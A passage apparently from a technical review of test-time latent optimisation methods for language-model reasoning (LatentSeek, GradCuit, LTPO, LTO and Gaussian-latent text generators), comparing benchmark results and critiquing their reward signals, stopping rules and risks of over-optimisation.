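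The independence garbles some of the output. One optimised answer begins "Let find this, let'll more understand", and others start with strings such as "thecy". Li and colleagues note that correct answers often follow such text, and conclude that the best reasoning for a language model need not resemble human reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model recovers from a bad opening once it resumes ordinary generation.

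The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. MATH-500 has harder problems than GSM8K, and AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a school competition. One prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the other asked for JSON, a structured format.

| Benchmark and format | First answer | Best-of-3 | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
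| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

Best-of-3 used the same self-assigned scores. LatentSeek's lead on GSM8K was 15 points with the JSON format but only about 3 points with boxed answers, so part of the gain probably comes from repairing the format. The smallest model answered 68% of GSM8K problems correctly with the boxed prompt but only 15% with JSON, so its main difficulty with JSON was evidently not arithmetic. LatentSeek raised the JSON figure to 44%.

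Later tests of LatentSeek gave very different results for the same model and benchmark. Li and colleagues report that it raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 50% to 79% with boxed answers. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 82% to 83% when allowing longer answers. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) reports an accuracy of only 53% with LatentSeek.

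### Guidance or a stopping rule

The reward could help LatentSeek by steering the latents or by determining when the search stops. It can't steer them much, because the size of the reward cancels out of the first update and the average search on GSM8K and MATH-500 made fewer than two updates. The cancellation occurs because LatentSeek uses the optimiser Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

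Two of Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the gain depends on when the search stops. In the first, they gave every answer a reward of −1, and accuracy on GSM8K with the JSON format fell from 77.2% to 63.0%, barely above the 61.6% of first answers. They conclude that the guidance is essential, but a constant reward of −1 also prevents the search from ever stopping at a good answer. In the second, the reward was −1 until the final answer matched the answer key, so the updates were essentially the same as with the constant reward and only the stopping rule differed. Accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over both formats, reached 90.2%.

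A search that checks candidates against the answer key measures how often at least one of them is correct, much like best-of-n selection with a perfect picker. In the paper's most striking result, which came from such a search, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 23.3% of the AIME problems with up to 256 updates, while GPT-4o solved 9.3% with a single attempt at each. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The comparison with GPT-4o therefore means little, even though the smaller model doesn't guess at random.

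Accuracy against an answer key also serves as a held-out score, which makes over-optimisation easier to detect in mathematics than in pictures. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of updates. It kept rising when the answer key was the reward, but when the model's own scores were the reward, it rose quickly and then levelled off for a while. They attribute this plateau to errors in the scores, which separated right from wrong answers on GSM8K about 83% of the time.

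A search that stops at the first accepted answer can return mostly wrong answers even when its scores are fairly accurate. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem is right 5% of the time, and the model accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Only 19% of accepted answers are right. Further rounds wouldn't help, because the search has already stopped. Li and colleagues also tried a separately trained reward model for mathematics. With it, two of the five models gave fewer correct answers than they did without search. They didn't report perplexity, which would have shown how far the garbled openings departed from ordinary text.

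### GradCuit

Yu and colleagues, whose team includes LatentSeek's first author, criticise LatentSeek's credit assignment because each latent receives a gradient only through the token it produces directly, although the reward depends on the whole answer. They also show a LatentSeek answer that contains "that that" and is still wrong after optimisation.

Their method, GradCuit (August 2026), puts the latents inside the network. It adds the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." to the prompt and takes the hidden states of this sentence at the middle layer as latents. The later layers can use these vectors when they compute every token of the answer. The update for latent i is therefore a sum over the whole answer:

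z_i ← z_i + ηR Σ_t ∇_{z_i} log π(x_t | earlier tokens, z).

The model still writes every token in the ordinary way, so the latents can't directly force two incompatible tokens next to each other. The reward is 0 if the model accepts its own final answer and −1 otherwise. Each update makes the rejected answer less likely, as in LatentSeek.

Yu and colleagues tested five models with both answer formats on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The averages below cover all 30 combinations. Best-of-5, LatentSeek and GradCuit used the same verification prompt.

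| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer, step by step | 57.9% |
| Best-of-5, scored by the model itself | 60.1% |
| LatentSeek | 60.8% |
| Most common of five answers | 62.1% |
| GradCuit | 64.5% |

LatentSeek's advantage over best-of-n selection nearly disappears here, and a simple vote among five answers outperforms both. GradCuit does best and generates an average of 2.4 answers per problem, including the first, but each update also requires a backward pass.

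A further test separates the sources of GradCuit's gain. With boxed answers, the models scored 60.5% without the added sentence and 62.0% with it. Random changes to the latents, with the same stopping rule, raised the score to 64.2%, and using the gradient instead raised it to 66.6%. Replacing random directions with the gradient therefore accounted for less than half of the total gain.

Even that part may not come from the direction alone. Adam's first step changed every number in the latents by about 0.001, while each random step had a total length of 0.001. The latents contain tens of thousands of numbers, so the first gradient step was well over a hundred times as long. A fair comparison would use steps of the same length for both searches.

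GradCuit has no penalty on the latents and no limit on their length. Only the small steps and the limit of ten updates restrain the search, and they keep most numbers in the latents within about 0.01 of their starting values. Yu and colleagues checked accuracy and found that varying the step size had little effect on the results. They didn't measure how often the model wrongly accepts its own answers, the error that a longer search would exploit.

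### Confidence as the reward

Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), from Ye, Liang and Shan's paper of October 2025, avoids writing out an answer in every round. It adds a few placeholder tokens to the prompt, usually between 2 and 10, and optimises their embeddings. Each round perturbs the embeddings H with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ, runs the network once and computes a reward. The update is

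H ← H + ηR(H + ε) ε/σ².

Like ZeNO's update, it needs no gradient from the network. After up to 20 rounds, the model writes one answer using the embeddings that had the highest reward.

The reward is the model's confidence about the next token at each placeholder. If P(v) is the probability of token v, the confidence at one position is

C = −(1/k) Σ log P(v), summed over the k most likely tokens.

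With k = 10, C is 2.3 when ten tokens split the probability evenly. It rises to 6.1 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and nine others share the rest, because the nine unlikely tokens have large negative log-probabilities. But C is even higher, at 11.8, when 128,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary of LLaMA-3.1, are all equally likely, because every log-probability is then −11.8. Nothing in the method keeps the embeddings in the range where C measures confidence.

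The published settings suggest that LTPO works mostly by keeping the highest-scoring embeddings, as in best-of-20 selection over random perturbations. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K, σ starts at 10 and η is 0.01. With a reward of about 5, the first perturbation changes each number in the embeddings by around 10, while the update that follows moves the centre of the search by only around 0.005 in each. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that the highest-scoring embeddings gave better answers than the final ones.

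The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B are percentages of correct answers. They include a control in which the placeholders stay unchanged. ASDiv-Aug is a set of elementary word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ASDiv-Aug | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No placeholders | 76.9 | 48.6 | 79.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Placeholders, not optimised | 80.7 | 46.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LTPO, same settings throughout | 80.3 | 45.8 | 88.1 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
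| LTPO, settings chosen per benchmark | 81.3 | 49.0 | 89.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

With the same settings throughout, optimisation slightly lowered accuracy on the three large benchmarks and solved one more problem on each AIME set. Most of the gain over the plain prompt came from adding the placeholders. However, the method took only 32 seconds on an AIME 2024 problem, compared with 63 for an ordinary answer, because its answers were about half as long. LatentSeek took more than 870 seconds.

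Ye and colleagues discuss over-optimisation. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer, 2220, had a reward of 4.8, while the incorrect answer 120 had 6.4. They prove that a small step towards higher confidence also improves expected correctness only when the gradients of the two are less than 90 degrees apart, but they don't show how often this holds. They also saw diminishing returns from more rounds, which they link to a possible gap between confidence and correctness. A direct test for this gap would compare the two over a whole benchmark as the search proceeds.

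### A reward trained on latent thoughts

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) worked mainly with Huginn-3.5B, an unusual language model that does start from an array of Gaussian noise. It passes this array through the same block of layers 32 times, together with the question, and turns the final state into text. Du and colleagues call the intermediate states latent thoughts. They trained a classifier to predict from these states whether the answer would be correct, and used its output as the reward r.

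Their method, LTO, runs the model 20 times with different noise. It then picks runs at random and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the 20. This is the rejection sampler from the theory of tilting, applied to a finite set of candidates, with β in place of α. As β approaches zero, it becomes best-of-20. Like best-of-n selection, LTO can exploit errors in the reward, but it can't drift because it only selects among the model's own samples.

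LTO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 32.6% to 38.5%, while a vote among the answers reached 33.3%. The gains on four other benchmarks were between 1.7 and 4 percentage points. The results on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simple word problems, show why the gains were small. All 20 answers were right for 486 problems and all were wrong for 454, so choosing among them could matter for only 60. LTO solved about 53 of those 60, compared with about 31 for a single run. The classifier chose well, but Huginn's noise has so little influence on its answers that knowing the noise's prior is of limited use.

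Du and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by raising the number of runs from 1 to 20, and accuracy improved steadily. But choosing among 20 candidates optimises the reward only lightly, since best-of-20 diverges from the original distribution by about 2 nats. Du and colleagues also prove that if the classifier's output is never off by more than ε, its errors change the proportion of correct answers by at most √(4ε/β). This correctly implies that errors can do more harm when the tilt is stronger, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. A misclassified run has an error of at least 0.5, and the largest β they tested was 0.1, so the bound is at least about 4.5 on a difference that can't exceed 1.

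The method also works with ordinary language models, where the classifier reads the hidden states of successive layers. These models have no starting noise, so Du and colleagues varied the runs by adding a different worked example to each prompt. On GSM8K, the method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22% to 39%, while voting reached 28%. The larger gain fits the explanation for Huginn, since the worked examples presumably change the answers more than Huginn's noise does.

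### Text generators that start from Gaussian noise

Some newer text generators produce a whole passage from Gaussian noise in one or a few steps. Their prior is known, so the theory for image generators applies to them with little change. Shin and colleagues used one of these generators, ELF, in their experiments with passages about science. Their latent sampler, NPO, scored almost as high as best-of-64 and well above ZeNO.

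With text, the reward's gradient can't pass through the choice of discrete tokens, even if the latent is Gaussian. NPO avoids this problem because it needs only reward values. Its passages stayed varied, but they could be varied without making sense, because a classifier for science might also reward scientific vocabulary in a meaningless order.

Peng, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation*, built a text generator around a Gaussian latent because a one-step generator produces all its tokens at once. Suppose it should write "good morning" or "thank you" with equal probability. If it sampled each word independently, half of its outputs would be "good you" or "thank morning". A shared latent can determine the phrase before the generator samples the words.

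Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder turns each training text into a vector, and a normalizing flow maps these vectors to latents that follow a Gaussian as closely as possible. In the second, a decoder learns to recover each text from its latent in a single step. Peng and colleagues prove that the distance between the generated texts and the real ones is at most the decoder's error plus the mismatch between the training latents and the Gaussian. The first stage therefore has to create the known prior, which is only as accurate as the flow.

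One of their methods for guiding the text is a latent search:

z ← z + η ∇_z R(ρ(G(z))).

G(z) contains the scores for every token at every position, and ρ turns them into a differentiable stand-in for text, such as a weighted blend of tokens. After the search, the generator samples the actual tokens once. Peng and colleagues report that guiding generation in one step balances quality and computation better than guiding a many-step text generator.

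The update has no term that keeps z typical, so it has the same weakness as an unconstrained image search. It also adds a loophole, because a blend of several words can score well even if no single choice of words does. Comparing the blend's reward with that of the finished text would reveal this.

As with a stochastic image sampler, changing the latents alone can't reach the tilted distribution exactly, because z doesn't fully determine the text. Suppose a latent leads to two texts with equal probability, and their rewards are 0 and 2. At α = 1, the tilted distribution favours the second text by 88 to 12. Changing the distribution of latents can make this latent more common, but its two texts remain equally likely unless the final draw of tokens is tilted too.
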